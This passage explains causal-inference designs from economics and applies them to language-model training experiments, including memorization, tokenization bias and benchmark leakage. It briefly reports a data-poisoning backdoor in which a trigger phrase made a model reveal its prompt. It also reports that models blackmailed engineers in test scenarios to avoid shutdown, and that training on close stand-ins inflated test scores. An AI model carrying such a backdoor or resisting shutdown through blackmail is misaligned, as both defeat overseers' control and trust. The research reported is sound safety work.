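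They also object that a trial yields only an average. Suppose that in a large trial half the untreated people earn $400 a week and half earn $600, while half the treated people earn $440 and half earn $640. The treatment may have raised everyone's earnings by $40, or it may have raised some people's from $400 to $640 and lowered the others' from $600 to $440. The data and the average gain are the same in both cases, but in the second, half the people lose $160 a week.

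Economists can reply that a government often needs the average, since multiplying it by the number of people gives the total benefit. They can also compute averages for smaller groups. If the trial recorded ability, separate estimates for strong and weak students would show the losses in the second case. Miguel and Kremer estimated first-year attendance gains of 10.0 points for the youngest pupils and 5.9 for the oldest. But dividing the sample makes each estimate less precise, and testing many groups produces false positives. The objection applies at least as much to comparisons without randomization, so it's a reason to be modest about trials but not to go back to regressions. Deaton later wrote that proponents and critics had learned from one another, at least to an extent.

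### Training the same network twice

Researchers have to train a network again to learn what it would have become with different training data. They can use the same seed and the same data in the same order, changing only the texts whose effect they want to measure. They don't need random assignment, because almost everything else is the same in both runs. The two models are the two potential outcomes for that seed.

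A trained model counts as one unit, however many prompts the researcher tests it on. Similarly, the 30,000 pupils in the Kenyan deworming trial were not independent observations, because pupils at the same school shared teachers and exposure to worms. Training with a different random seed might show a different effect, so estimating the average effect across seeds takes many pairs of treated and control runs.

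Controlled training experiments take a lot of computing time. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, a fully open language model with 1.5 billion weights. This took 15 days on a machine with eight H100 chips, and they estimated that a model with 7 billion weights would need several weeks on sixteen such machines. To reduce the computing time per experiment, they ran ten experiments in a single training run. The experiments altered 3.7 billion of the 210 billion training tokens, or 1.8%. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated this with models of three other sizes, up to 2.7 billion weights.

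Five of the ten were replications of earlier work, and all five succeeded:

| Subject | Result with the 1.5-billion-weight model |
|---|---|
| Leaked test answers | Four repetitions in the training data raised scores on the leaked questions by about 1 point, and 144 repetitions by 19 points |
| Secret strings | Strings of rare tokens were the easiest for the model to memorize |
| Completing texts | The model completed 74.4% of selected passages word for word, although it had never read them in exactly that form |
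| Poisoned data | After training on planted texts, a trigger phrase made the model reveal much more of its prompt |
| Forgetting | The model predicted a batch of data much better just after training on it, then lost much of that gain |

These were conceptual replications, meaning that the same patterns appeared in a different model, though the exact numbers could differ. Leaked answers had somewhat smaller effects than in the earlier study.

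The run also produced new results. In one experiment, a program inserted facts about fictional people and places into the training data. Every 1,000 training steps, it measured the probability the model assigned to those facts and adjusted how often they appeared in later data. By the end, the model correctly answered 25% of questions about them. Another experiment replaced 0.09% of the data with synthetic math problems. The model became much better at such problems, including some that needed more steps than any it had trained on.

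### Interference between experiments

Bordt and Pawelczyk face the same problem as researchers who treat neighboring schools, because planted math problems might change how the model memorizes secret strings. They define ten experiments as independent if the result of each has the same distribution whichever of the other nine are present, a condition they note is closely related to the no-interference assumption in causal inference. If the experiments are independent, the effect each would have had on its own is its result in the shared run minus the result in a run with no experiments.

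A complete check would require training the model with every combination of experiments, 1,024 in all. They used a test that required less training. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they briefly trained the model with data from one experiment at a time, which made up about 1% of the training data, and measured the outcomes of the other experiments. Then they trained it on data from all the experiments together.

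To see whether the test could detect interactions, they first applied it to standard benchmarks that they expected to overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on a harder set, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 points. They found no significant interactions among their own experiments, though the test was unsuitable for the experiment on completing texts.

Brief training from a checkpoint may miss effects that build up over a full run, so finding no interference this way doesn't prove that the experiments are independent. The five successful replications are separate evidence that the experiments did not interfere with one another. The final model was also almost as accurate as one trained without any experiments (55.15% against 55.51% on 10,000 benchmark questions that the experiments had not touched). Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend the method for small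 changes to the data that have specific effects. Experiments could interfere with each other if they target similar behavior or if one changes a large part of the data.

### Training that carries over and training that doesn't

A well-controlled training experiment can still mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, from behaving badly in ethical dilemmas. In fictional scenarios that Anthropic had published the year before, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

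The obvious treatment, training on good responses to similar scenarios, improved older Claude models' scores on the test but not on separate audits of their behavior. Training the models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better, reducing misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though the models didn't face the dilemmas themselves in this training. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

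Training on similar scenarios did cause the test scores to rise, but the test was a stand-in for good behavior in general, and training on material so close to it made the scores a less reliable measure of that behavior. A researcher with only the scores would have concluded that the training worked. Miguel and Kremer avoided a similar problem by counting pupils on unannounced visits and ignoring attendance on days when nurses handed out drugs, since children might have come just for the medicine.

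### Why a behavior arose

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that a science of AI has to study training. They consider experiments on a finished model too narrow, because these can show why the model gave a certain output on a certain input, and they think it is more scientific to ask why the model developed that behavior.

Their best example concerns neurons that respond to only one kind of object. Researchers once hoped that such neurons would make networks easy to understand, but later found that they can harm a network's performance. A study of training showed that they are left over from an early stage of learning. Someone who looked only at the finished network could have described these neurons and tested their effects, but would have had trouble explaining why they were there.

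Experiments during training can also test whether one development causes another. Biderman and colleagues describe a study of language models that suddenly acquired internal representations of sentence structure and soon afterwards improved at grammar. Something else might have caused both developments, so the researchers changed when the first occurred and confirmed that it helped cause the second.

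Some safety researchers think waiting for this kind of understanding is impractical when companies are already releasing models. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, but believe that many safety failures recur because developers patch behavior without learning where it came from. They suggest measuring progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before training ends, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want.

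Their argument is convincing for questions about origins, but many practical questions are not about origins. An engineer who needs to know whether disabling a component will stop a harmful output can test that on the finished model. Even for origins, a training experiment only measures the effect of a cause that somebody has already thought of. An undesirable behavior may have many possible causes in billions of words of text, and testing each one requires more training. Small models are cheaper to train, but Bordt and Pawelczyk found that leaked test answers had larger effects in larger models, and that their smallest model, with 179 million weights, did not learn the math problems at all.

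## Natural experiments in economics

Governments don't set minimum wages at random, so economists study such policies through natural experiments, such as a law that took effect in one state but not in a neighboring one. Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, instrumental variables or regression discontinuity. Each design makes up for the lack of full random assignment with an assumption that the data can support but not prove.

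### Difference-in-differences

On April 1, 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighboring Pennsylvania kept its minimum at $4.25. Standard theory predicts that competitive employers will cut jobs when they have to pay more. To test this, Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the increase and again seven to eight months after it. They counted each part-time worker as half a full-time one.

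| Average workers per restaurant | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.1 |

A comparison of New Jersey before and after would mix the effect of the higher wage with everything else that happened in 1992, including a worsening regional economy. A comparison of the two states after the increase would ignore the fact that Pennsylvania's restaurants were larger to begin with. Difference-in-differences deals with both problems by subtracting one change from the other:

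effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

The result is 0.6 − (−2.1) = 2.7 workers per restaurant, or 2.76 before rounding. Employment in New Jersey rose by about 13% relative to Pennsylvania, although theory had predicted a fall.

The key assumption is parallel trends: without the minimum wage increase, average employment would have changed by the same amount in both states. In potential-outcomes notation, the average change in Y(0) is the same for the treated and the untreated. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption, because 2.1 of the 2.7 workers come from subtracting Pennsylvania's decline. If employment at New Jersey's restaurants would have stayed the same without the increase, the increase created only 0.6 jobs per restaurant.

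Card and Krueger checked this by looking at New Jersey restaurants that already paid at least $5.00, which the law hardly affected. These restaurants lost 2.16 workers on average, almost the same as the 2.28 lost by Pennsylvania restaurants that gave employment figures in both surveys. But there was only one survey before the increase, so it couldn't show whether employment in the two states had moved together in earlier years. Angrist and Pischke find the design most convincing when a study shows a long history. Their example is a graph by John Donohue and Justin Wolfers of homicide rates in the United States and Canada over half a century. The rates moved roughly in parallel even as American policy on the death penalty changed sharply, which suggests that executions had little effect on murder.

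The New Jersey estimate was also imprecise. Its standard error was about 1.4, so it was only just statistically significant, and even that standard error assumes the restaurants were independent. If something else had affected fast food across New Jersey in 1992, surveying more restaurants there would not have separated its effect from that of the wage increase, since only one state had raised its wage.

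Economists disputed the survey data. The interviewers had called 11 restaurants twice by mistake, and the mismatches between the two sets of answers suggested that about 30% of the variation in reported employment was error. David Neumark and William Wascher then collected payroll records from 230 restaurants. In *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, they reported that changes in employment varied three times as much in the telephone survey as in the payroll data. They concluded from the payroll data that fast-food employment in New Jersey had fallen by roughly 4 to 5% relative to Pennsylvania. In their reply, Card and Krueger pointed out that Richard Berman, who ran a policy group with ties to the restaurant industry, had assembled the first of these payroll records. They used government employment records instead and found little effect in either direction.

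Random errors in reported employment make a difference-in-differences estimate less precise but don't push it up or down on average. Such errors could have made the original estimate too high, but their presence doesn't mean that it was. After this exchange, the evidence that the increase created jobs looked weak, but neither side had found large job losses.

### Instrumental variables

Sometimes an outside event changes only the chance that a person gets a treatment, as the American draft lotteries did during the Vietnam War. Angrist (1990) used these lotteries in *Lifetime Earnings and the Vietnam Era Draft Lottery* to measure how military service affects later earnings. A simple comparison of veterans with other men is hard to interpret because men with poor civilian prospects were probably more likely to enlist, but the military also screened out many candidates. Half of those examined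 in 1970 failed.

In a televised drawing, officials gave every birthdate a number from 1 to 365. The government later announced a ceiling (195 in the 1970 lottery) and could draft only men with numbers up to it. Among white men born in 1950, 35.3% of those eligible for the draft served, compared with 19.3% of the others. In 1981 the eligible men earned $488 less on average. Most of them had never served, so the loss must have been much larger for those who served because of the lottery. A formula named after the statistician Abraham Wald makes the adjustment:

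effect of service = (earnings of eligible − earnings of ineligible) / (share of eligible who served − share of ineligible who served)

Dividing −$488 by 0.159 gives a loss of about $3,070 a year. Across the groups Angrist studied, white veterans lost about 15% of their earnings in the early 1980s, roughly the effect of having two fewer years of civilian work experience. The estimates for nonwhite veterans were too imprecise to show an effect. Angrist, Chen and Song (2011) found in *Long-Term Consequences of Vietnam-Era Conscription* that the penalty had largely disappeared by the early 1990s.

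Draft eligibility is an instrument, meaning something that changes who gets a treatment but is unrelated to the confounders. Eligibility was plausibly unrelated to them because it was set by lottery, and earnings records support this. In 1969, before the lottery could affect earnings, eligible men born in 1950 earned $2 less than ineligible men born that year, but in 1971 they earned $326 less.

An instrument must also satisfy the exclusion restriction, meaning that it affects the outcome only through the treatment. Random assignment does not guarantee this. For instance, a man with a low lottery number might have stayed in college to avoid the draft and then earned more because of his education. Angrist thought that such behavior would make the true loss from service larger than the estimate, and he found no sign in other data that lottery numbers were related to anything except service.

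Men born in 1953 provide a further check because they received lottery numbers but the government drafted none of them. A low number raised their rate of service by only about 4 percentage points. Among the white men in this group, those with low numbers earned about as much as those with higher numbers. If a low number had reduced earnings other than through military service, a gap would probably have appeared here too.

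### Regression discontinuity

Many rules treat people differently on either side of a cutoff. Americans can legally buy alcohol from their 21st birthday, though people a few weeks short of 21 are otherwise much like people a few weeks past it. Regression discontinuity uses such cutoffs:

effect at the cutoff = average outcome just above it − average outcome just below it

Economists fit a smooth line to the data on each side of the cutoff and measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. Carpenter and Dobkin (2009), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, found that at age 21 the number of days on which people drink jumps by 21% and the death rate by 9%. The working-paper version reports jumps of 14% in deaths from motor vehicle accidents, 15% in suicides and 30% in alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related deaths.

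If drinking causes the whole increase in deaths, the legal age is an instrument for drinking, and we can calculate the effect as in the draft study. Dividing the 9% increase in deaths by the 21% increase in drinking days gives about 0.43, so 10% more drinking days means about 4.3% more deaths. The exclusion restriction could fail here too, because licensed gun dealers also could not sell handguns to people under 21. Handgun access might account for some of the suicides, but it is a less likely explanation for the car accidents.

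The key assumption is that average potential outcomes change smoothly across the cutoff, so that any jump comes from the treatment. This assumption can fail if people choose their side of the cutoff. In Israel, which caps classes at 40 pupils, a school with 41 pupils in a grade usually splits them into two small classes, while a school with 39 has one large class. Joshua Angrist and Victor Lavy compared such schools and found that smaller classes raised achievement. Chile has similar cutoffs at multiples of 45, but Angrist and Pischke recount that families there differed considerably just above and just below the cutoffs, probably because wealthier parents had sought out schools with smaller classes. Economists can check for such sorting by comparing background characteristics on each side or by seeing whether pupils with particular characteristics bunch near the cutoff. People can't change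 their date of birth, so the drinking age is a particularly clean case. But a jump at 21 measures the effect of legal access at 21, and the effect at 18 could be larger or smaller.

### Local average treatment effects

The draft study's estimate also applies only to some people. In 1994 Guido Imbens and Angrist worked out which ones, in a paper called *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*. They considered what each person would do under either value of the instrument. For white men born in 1950, the service rates in the draft study imply these shares:

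| Type | Serves if eligible | Serves if ineligible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers, who volunteer anyway | Yes | Yes | 19% |
| Never-takers, such as men who fail the medical | No | No | 65% |
| Compliers | Yes | No | 16% |

Eligibility makes no difference to whether always-takers or never-takers serve, so by the exclusion restriction it makes no difference to their earnings. The whole gap of $488 must come from the compliers:

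earnings gap = share of compliers × average effect of service on compliers

Dividing the gap by the share of compliers, as the Wald formula does, therefore gives the average effect among compliers. Imbens and Angrist called this the local average treatment effect. It does not measure the effect on always-takers or never-takers.

The argument also assumes monotonicity, which means that there are no defiers, people who would serve only if they were ineligible. Suppose that 20% of men are compliers who lose $2,000 a year by serving and 4% are defiers who lose $8,000. Eligible men then earn only $80 a year less on average than ineligible men, because the defiers among them avoid service. The difference in service rates is 16 points, so the Wald formula gives a loss of $500, which is smaller than the loss in either group. Defiers seem unlikely in a draft lottery, but they are easier to imagine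 when the instrument is something like a judge's leniency, since a judge who is harsh on thieves may be lenient with drug users.

Angrist had already recognized in 1990 that the lottery showed the effect of service only on men who joined because of the draft. That estimate is the right one for judging how much conscription cost the men it took, but it is a doubtful guide to the effect of a career in today's all-volunteer army.

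If effects differ between people, two valid instruments can produce different estimates because each reflects the effect on its own compliers. Economists used to take such a disagreement as a sign that at least one instrument was invalid, but it can also reflect these differences between compliers.

### Whether a local effect answers the question

In *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development* (2010), Angus Deaton argued that economists were working in the wrong order, because researchers who take whatever instrument is available let it determine their question. He likened this to letting a light fall anywhere and then claiming to have been looking for whatever it shows. The compliers may not be the people a government wants to know about, and the researcher usually can't identify them individually.

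James Heckman and Sergio Urzua made a related case in *Comparing IV with Structural Models* (2010). They wanted economists to start with a policy question, define the effect that would answer it, and only then ask what data and assumptions they need. Suppose a government is considering a subsidy for college tuition. Economists can use a law on the school-leaving age to estimate the returns to education for teenagers it kept in school. But the subsidy would attract people who were already close to going to college, and their returns may be quite different. Heckman prefers to model how people decide, estimate how the effect of education varies with their reluctance to get it, and then calculate the average effect for the people whose decisions the new policy would change.

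Imbens replied in *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2010). He agreed that compliers are rarely the group a researcher would have chosen. But when people don't all follow their assignment, the data alone don't identify the average effect for everyone. He preferred to report the effect that the design does identify and keep any extrapolation separate, so that readers can judge the extra assumptions.

Angrist and Pischke say they aren't very worried by critics' complaint that researchers now look for good answers instead of good questions. They argue that all evidence, including the data behind a structural model, comes from a particular time and place, so the sensible response to a narrow result is to collect more results. For example, estimates from the Israeli class-size cutoffs were much the same as those from Tennessee's STAR experiment, which randomly assigned more than 10,000 young children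 to classes of different sizes. This agreement makes it less likely that smaller classes help only in one country, though it can't show what would happen if a whole nation suddenly had to hire thousands of extra teachers.

The economists in this dispute differed on how far to trust the model that extends a result from one group of people to another, not on the mathematics. A government thinking of raising the school-leaving age again needs something close to the local effect, so Deaton's complaint has little force there. Heckman is right that studying the leaving-age law, however carefully, can't establish the effect of the tuition subsidy. LaLonde's comparison with a randomized trial is a good reason to be wary of models of who takes part in a program, but economists can reduce the risk by checking a model's predictions against natural experiments before using it on an untried policy.

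### Weak instruments

The finding that an extra year of schooling raised earnings by 9%, described earlier, comes from a 1991 study by Angrist and Krueger. American children born early in the year tend to start school older, so they reach the legal leaving age after less schooling. Angrist and Krueger used the quarter of birth as an instrument. Among men born in the 1930s, those born from January to March had about 0.11 fewer years of schooling than those born later in the year and earned about 1.1% less. Dividing the earnings gap by the schooling gap gives the simplest estimate, a Wald ratio of about 10% per year of school, slightly above the 9% from a version with more instruments.

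An instrument is weak if it barely changes the treatment. Dividing the earnings gap by 0.11 multiplies any error in the gap by about nine. Suppose that being born in winter lowers earnings by 0.5% for some other reason, such as poorer health in childhood. Schooling would then explain only 0.6 percentage points of the gap, and the true return would be about 5.5%.

Using many weak instruments creates another problem. In some versions of the study, Angrist and Krueger combined quarter of birth with year and state of birth to make as many as 180 instruments. They used two-stage least squares, which predicts each man's schooling from the instruments and then relates earnings to the predicted schooling. With enough instruments, the predictions fit chance patterns in the sample, and so pick up some of the differences in schooling caused by ability and family background. This moves the estimate towards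 the ordinary regression estimate that the instruments were meant to improve on.

John Bound, David Jaeger and Regina Baker showed in 1995 how misleading this could be. They assigned each man a random quarter of birth, which could not affect his schooling, and reran the analysis. The estimates were close to those from an ordinary regression, and the standard errors did not indicate a problem. The test resembles the comparison with random networks that Méloux and colleagues later proposed for probes. Angrist and Pischke call the 1995 critique influential and present such reexaminations as mostly constructive.

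Economists now routinely report how strongly their instruments predict the treatment. A common rule of thumb is that the F-statistic, which measures this strength, should be above 10. A high F-statistic is not evidence that the exclusion restriction holds. Instruments still have a mixed record in finance. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), a reanalysis, found that claims based on instruments were 18 percentage points less likely to reproduce than claims based on difference-in-differences.

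### Treatment that starts at different times

New Jersey raised its wage once, but many policies spread from state to state over several years. For decades, economists handled this with a two-way fixed effects regression:

outcome = state constant + year constant + β × treated + error

The constants account for lasting differences between states and changes common to all of them, and β is supposed to be the effect of treatment. β equals the difference-in-differences when there are two groups and two periods, but it can have the wrong sign when states are treated at different times.

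Suppose a policy adds one job per restaurant in its first year and raises the total gain to four jobs in its second. State A adopts it in year 2 and state B in year 3. Nothing else changes.

| Jobs added per restaurant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| State B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average effect while the policy is in force is (1 + 4 + 1) / 3 = 2 jobs. The regression averages two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, A gains one job relative to B, which is correct. Between years 2 and 3, B gains one job but A gains three, so the policy appears to eliminate two jobs in B. The regression's estimate is the average of 1 and −2, or −0.5, even though the policy created jobs everywhere. The estimate is wrong because the second comparison uses A, which already has the policy, as a control for B. In effect, the regression gives a negative weight to A's gain in year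 3.

Corrected estimators use only untreated observations as controls. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna estimate a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period:

effect = (outcome now − outcome just before adoption) − (change over the same time among units still untreated)

They then average these effects with weights that are never negative. Kirill Borusyak, Xavier Jaravel and Jann Spiess instead estimate the state and year constants only from untreated observations. They use these constants to predict what each treated unit's outcome would have been without treatment, and average the differences between actual and predicted outcomes. If the example included a state C that never adopted the policy, both methods would give the right answer, 2, while the old regression would give 1. Without C, neither method can estimate the effects in year 3, because no untreated state remains.

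These discoveries cast doubt on a large body of published work. To see how much the old regression had distorted these results, Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to search 16,094 records from ten leading economics journals and reproduce eligible results, which took about two weeks on a laptop. This produced 1,430 specifications from 116 papers. Switching to the Callaway–Sant'Anna approach changed the sign of the estimate in 14.9% of comparisons, and switching to the Borusyak approach did so in 12.0%. Many of those estimates were close to zero and changed sign because of noise. After allowing for this, Hull estimated the probability that the old regression gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at 2.4% by one approach and 0.7% by the other.

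The median share of negative weight, which comes from the problematic comparisons, was 1.4%, far less than in the example. The corrected methods were less precise, with standard errors that were on average 40% larger with the Callaway–Sant'Anna approach and 9% larger with the Borusyak approach. Sign changes were more common in studies where many units were already treated at the start, so researchers can easily spot the risk in advance. All of these methods still assume parallel trends, so agreement between them is not evidence that the assumption holds.

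### The spread of the designs

Natural experiments are now standard in much of empirical economics. *Data Types and Empirical Methods in 27 Top Economics Journals* (Feng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 3,125 empirical papers from 2014 to 2018. Among the papers with data on individual people, firms or similar units, nearly half used two-stage least squares and about a quarter used difference-in-differences. Shares are lower in collections that include older and unpublished work. *Causal Claims in Economics* (2025), which covered working papers going back to 1980, found that 21.4% of papers in urban economics used difference-in-differences, as did 18.4% in labor economics and 17.1% in public economics.

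*Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) gives the most recent figures, based on a search of about 44,000 papers for the names of methods. In 2024, 63% of papers in applied microeconomics mentioned an experimental or quasi-experimental method, compared with 47% in finance and 39% in a group combining macroeconomics and other fields. Finance and macroeconomics are about where applied microeconomics was in 2008–2010, and most of their growth comes from difference-in-differences. As with the earlier count of phrases such as "identification strategy", a mention does not guarantee a good design.

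Macroeconomics lagged partly because macroeconomists responded differently to the criticisms of the 1970s and 1980s. After the Lucas critique, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott proposed using theory to compare policy rules, and many macroeconomists followed them. Christopher Sims complained in 1980 that the assumptions behind the large models were hard to believe. He proposed describing statistically how variables such as output and prices move together over time. According to Angrist and Pischke, his complaint did not set off the search for better research designs that took place in labor economics.

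Causal effects are also harder to measure in macroeconomics. A central bank sets one interest rate for a whole country, so there is no untreated group, and it often cuts the rate because it expects a recession, which makes cuts look harmful in a simple comparison. National data also provide few observations. Economists can instead compare regions, such as states that received more federal spending with states that received less. But if the spending leads the central bank to raise interest rates, the higher rates affect every state, and comparing states removes that effect along with other nationwide changes. The comparison can show how much more one state grew than another, but estimating the effect on the whole country requires a model of the economy.

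## Natural experiments in the training of language models

Economists look for natural experiments because they can't rerun a state's history with a different minimum wage. Researchers can retrain a neural network on different data, but this is often too expensive for large models. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tracked how often terms appeared in a model's training data and how the model came to represent them, but made no causal claims because retraining would have cost too much.

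Retraining can also measure the wrong effect. Suppose a publisher wants to know whether a particular model has memorized its articles. Researchers commonly train many models, some with an article and some without, and average over runs with different starting weights and data orders. This measures what models of that type tend to memorize rather than what this one did. Repeating the original run with the same seed and one article removed would come closer, but every article would need its own run. Two studies by Pietro Lesci and colleagues instead use designs from economics to estimate causal effects from a single training run.

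### Memorization in the Pythia models

In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) define memorization as the effect that training on a text has on a model's ability to predict that text. They studied Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI with 70 million to 12 billion weights. The training program feeds each model batches of 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens each and adjusts the weights after every batch. EleutherAI published the data in the order the program used it, along with a checkpoint for every 1,000 batches.

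The treatment is the step at which the model trains on a text. The outcome is the text's log-likelihood, the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each token. It is negative, and values closer to zero mean better predictions. It is measured in nats, and a gain of one nat multiplies the text's probability by e, or about 2.7.

A text's log-likelihood rises after the model trains on it, but part of the rise is general improvement, since the model is getting better at predicting all text. Lesci and colleagues measured the general improvement on held-out texts, which the program never used for training, and subtracted it:

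effect = (trained texts now − trained texts just before their step) − (held-out texts now − held-out texts at that earlier time)

Suppose that the program trains on a group of texts between steps 9,000 and 10,000, with these invented averages:

| Average log-likelihood | Step 9,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained texts | −5,100 | −5,020 | −4,890 |
| Held-out texts | −5,140 | −5,090 | −4,940 |

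At step 10,000 the trained texts have gained 80 nats and the held-out texts 50, so memorization is 30 nats. By step 50,000 the gains are 210 and 200, and memorization has fallen to 10 nats. Comparing the two groups directly at step 10,000 would give 70 nats, because the trained texts were already 40 nats easier to predict. Over a 2,000-token sequence, 30 nats makes each token about 1.5% more probable on average. That difference is too small to notice in the model's output but can be measured over many texts.

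Each batch has its own treatment date and the effect fades, so the older two-way fixed effects regression can fail. Lesci and colleagues used the Callaway–Sant'Anna method with only held-out texts as controls. They sampled 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, and their main analysis used 96 checkpoints from the first pass through the data. They ran all the experiments on one server with a single A100 chip.

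Larger models memorized more and kept it longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorization. The pattern in the 12-billion-weight model could be predicted from the pattern in the 410-million-weight model. Texts had the largest immediate effect early in training, when the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, was high. But by the end of the first pass, the models had forgotten much of that early text and remembered the last batches best. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large early updates overwrite older information and small late ones preserve it. A developer who must train on sensitive text could therefore put it early in the run.

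The design identifies the effect of training at a given step, but not why the effect differs between steps. All the Pythia models followed the same kind of learning-rate schedule, so texts that came late in training always came when the learning rate was low. Separating the effect of timing from that of the learning rate would take runs with different schedules. The results also depend on how memorization is measured. Pythia's developers had earlier found that a text's position made no difference to memorization, and Lesci and colleagues suspect that the two studies disagree because they used different measures and statistical methods. When Lesci and colleagues counted only how often the model's top guess was correct, most of the immediate memorization in the 410-million-weight model disappeared.

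### Random order and parallel trends

One of the estimate's two assumptions is no anticipation, meaning that a treatment has no effect before it happens. Employers who know that the minimum wage will rise may stop hiring before it does, but a model's weights can't depend on a batch it has not yet processed.

The other assumption, parallel trends, is that the model's performance on the treated texts would have improved by the same amount as on the held-out ones if it had not trained on them. Card and Krueger could only argue that fast-food employment in Pennsylvania was a good guide to fast-food employment in New Jersey. EleutherAI shuffled the Pythia data, so chance decided which texts went into which batch, and anyone can look up the order. In this respect the study is closer to the draft lottery than to most difference-in-differences studies in economics.

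The held-out texts are a weaker part of the design. They came from the original dataset's validation set, while the models trained on a version without near-duplicates, so the held-out and training texts may differ slightly. Difference-in-differences removes a constant gap between them but not a growing one. Researchers can check for a growing gap at the checkpoints before each batch, of which late batches have dozens. They could also use batches that training has not yet reached as controls, since the random order makes them comparable.

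Like most designs in economics, this one estimates an average over a group, so the publisher can't use it to determine whether the model memorized one particular article. The shuffle also doesn't make the publisher's articles resemble other text, so estimating even an average for those articles would require held-out articles of a similar kind.

### A cutoff in the vocabulary

The second study uses regression discontinuity to examine tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters (or bytes) and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair in a sample of text. Each merge creates a new subword, such as "he" or "llo", and subwords are ranked in the order they are created. The developer keeps the first K subwords, often a round number such as 32,000. If "hello" ranks just above the cutoff, it is one token, but if it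 ranks just below, the software splits it, perhaps into "he" and "llo".

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) asked in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* how much the probability a model gives to the same letters changes when they are one token instead of two. For a perfect model the probability doesn't change, because the text is the same. For an untrained model the change is large. If 32,000 tokens are equally likely, "hello" has a probability of 1/32,000 as one token and (1/32,000)² as two, a difference of about 10.4 nats in log probability.

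Comparing all the words inside a trained model's vocabulary with all those outside would be misleading, because the vocabulary contains the more common ones. But the subwords ranked 31,990 and 32,010 should be about equally common. Using a window of 5,000 subwords around the cutoff, Lesci and colleagues fitted

average log-probability = a + b × rank + effect × (1 if in the vocabulary, 0 if not) + error

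They trained their own models for this, mostly on a small general dataset. An effect measured in nats becomes a probability ratio when e is raised to that power:

| Model and tokenization method | Effect in nats | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million weights, byte-pair encoding | 2.88 | 17.8 |
| 57 million weights, WordPiece | 2.51 | 12.3 |
| 850 million weights, byte-pair encoding | about 1 | about 2.7 |

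In the first case, a typical subword just inside the cutoff had a probability of about 1 in 2,250, while one just outside had a probability of about 1 in 40,000. The effect dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps and then slowly grew, even as the model improved overall. It was about the same at 340 million weights as at 850 million, so it may persist in larger models, but 850 million is tiny by current standards. Lesci and colleagues tested only English, but they suggest that the effect could disadvantage languages whose words tokenizers tend to split into more pieces.

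The main assumption is that, apart from the treatment, log-probability changes smoothly with rank. This is plausible because the developer sets K in advance and a subword can't change its own rank to cross the cutoff. The estimates were unstable with windows of fewer than 500 subwords but stable with at least 1,000 on each side. Subwords can also interfere with one another. Once "hello" is a token, the token "he" appears less often, so Lesci and colleagues excluded subwords that are contained in longer ones in the vocabulary.

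Unlike the shuffled batches, this design estimates an effect only for subwords near the cutoff. The effect was smaller at a cutoff of 8,000, where the subwords are more common, but similar at 32,000 and 128,000. Estimates near the cutoff are relevant to a developer deciding whether to enlarge a vocabulary slightly. Doubling the vocabulary is a different treatment because it changes how the software splits a lot of text at once.

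### Dates as natural experiments

Other researchers have used dates to look for leaked benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If the questions and answers get into the training data, a model's score exaggerates its ability. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, used benchmarks released between 2018 and 2021 and eight models that another team had trained on web pages collected in different years, from 2017 to 2024. If copies of a benchmark had spread across the web after its release, models trained on later pages should have assigned higher probability to the correct answers. A staggered difference-in-differences analysis showed no such increase, and accuracy on one group of questions fell by about one point.

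This is useful evidence against a large leak, but every benchmark was public from 2021 onwards, so the design had no untreated control for those years. Su and colleagues included constants for each question and each year, and if they fitted these to all the data at once, a leak that grew as copies spread could have biased the result. They also searched a sample of the training text for matching passages and found few, mostly from pages such as WikiHow. They accepted that this search couldn't rule out leaks.

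*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared models whose training data ended before a benchmark's release with models whose data ended later. Nine of the 11 benchmarks had no control group, because the training data of all 12 models in the main dataset ended late enough that it could have included the questions. A larger collection of 69 models added only a few old, weak models for comparison. On one set of math problems, the estimated effect was positive or negative depending on how the researchers averaged the questions. The old models differed too much from the newer ones, as the PSID men had from LaLonde's trainees. The estimate became stable only with a benchmark released in the middle of the range of training cutoff dates, so that models of similar ability fell on both sides.

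Comparing texts from a narrower period can make the two groups more alike. *SoK* (2024), a review of methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, compared scientific papers from just before and just after a model's data cutoff. The two sets of papers were almost indistinguishable, with a score of 0.534, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A method that separates them well is therefore probably detecting training rather than changes in what scientists write about. But this comparison requires knowing the cutoff date and having enough documents close to it.

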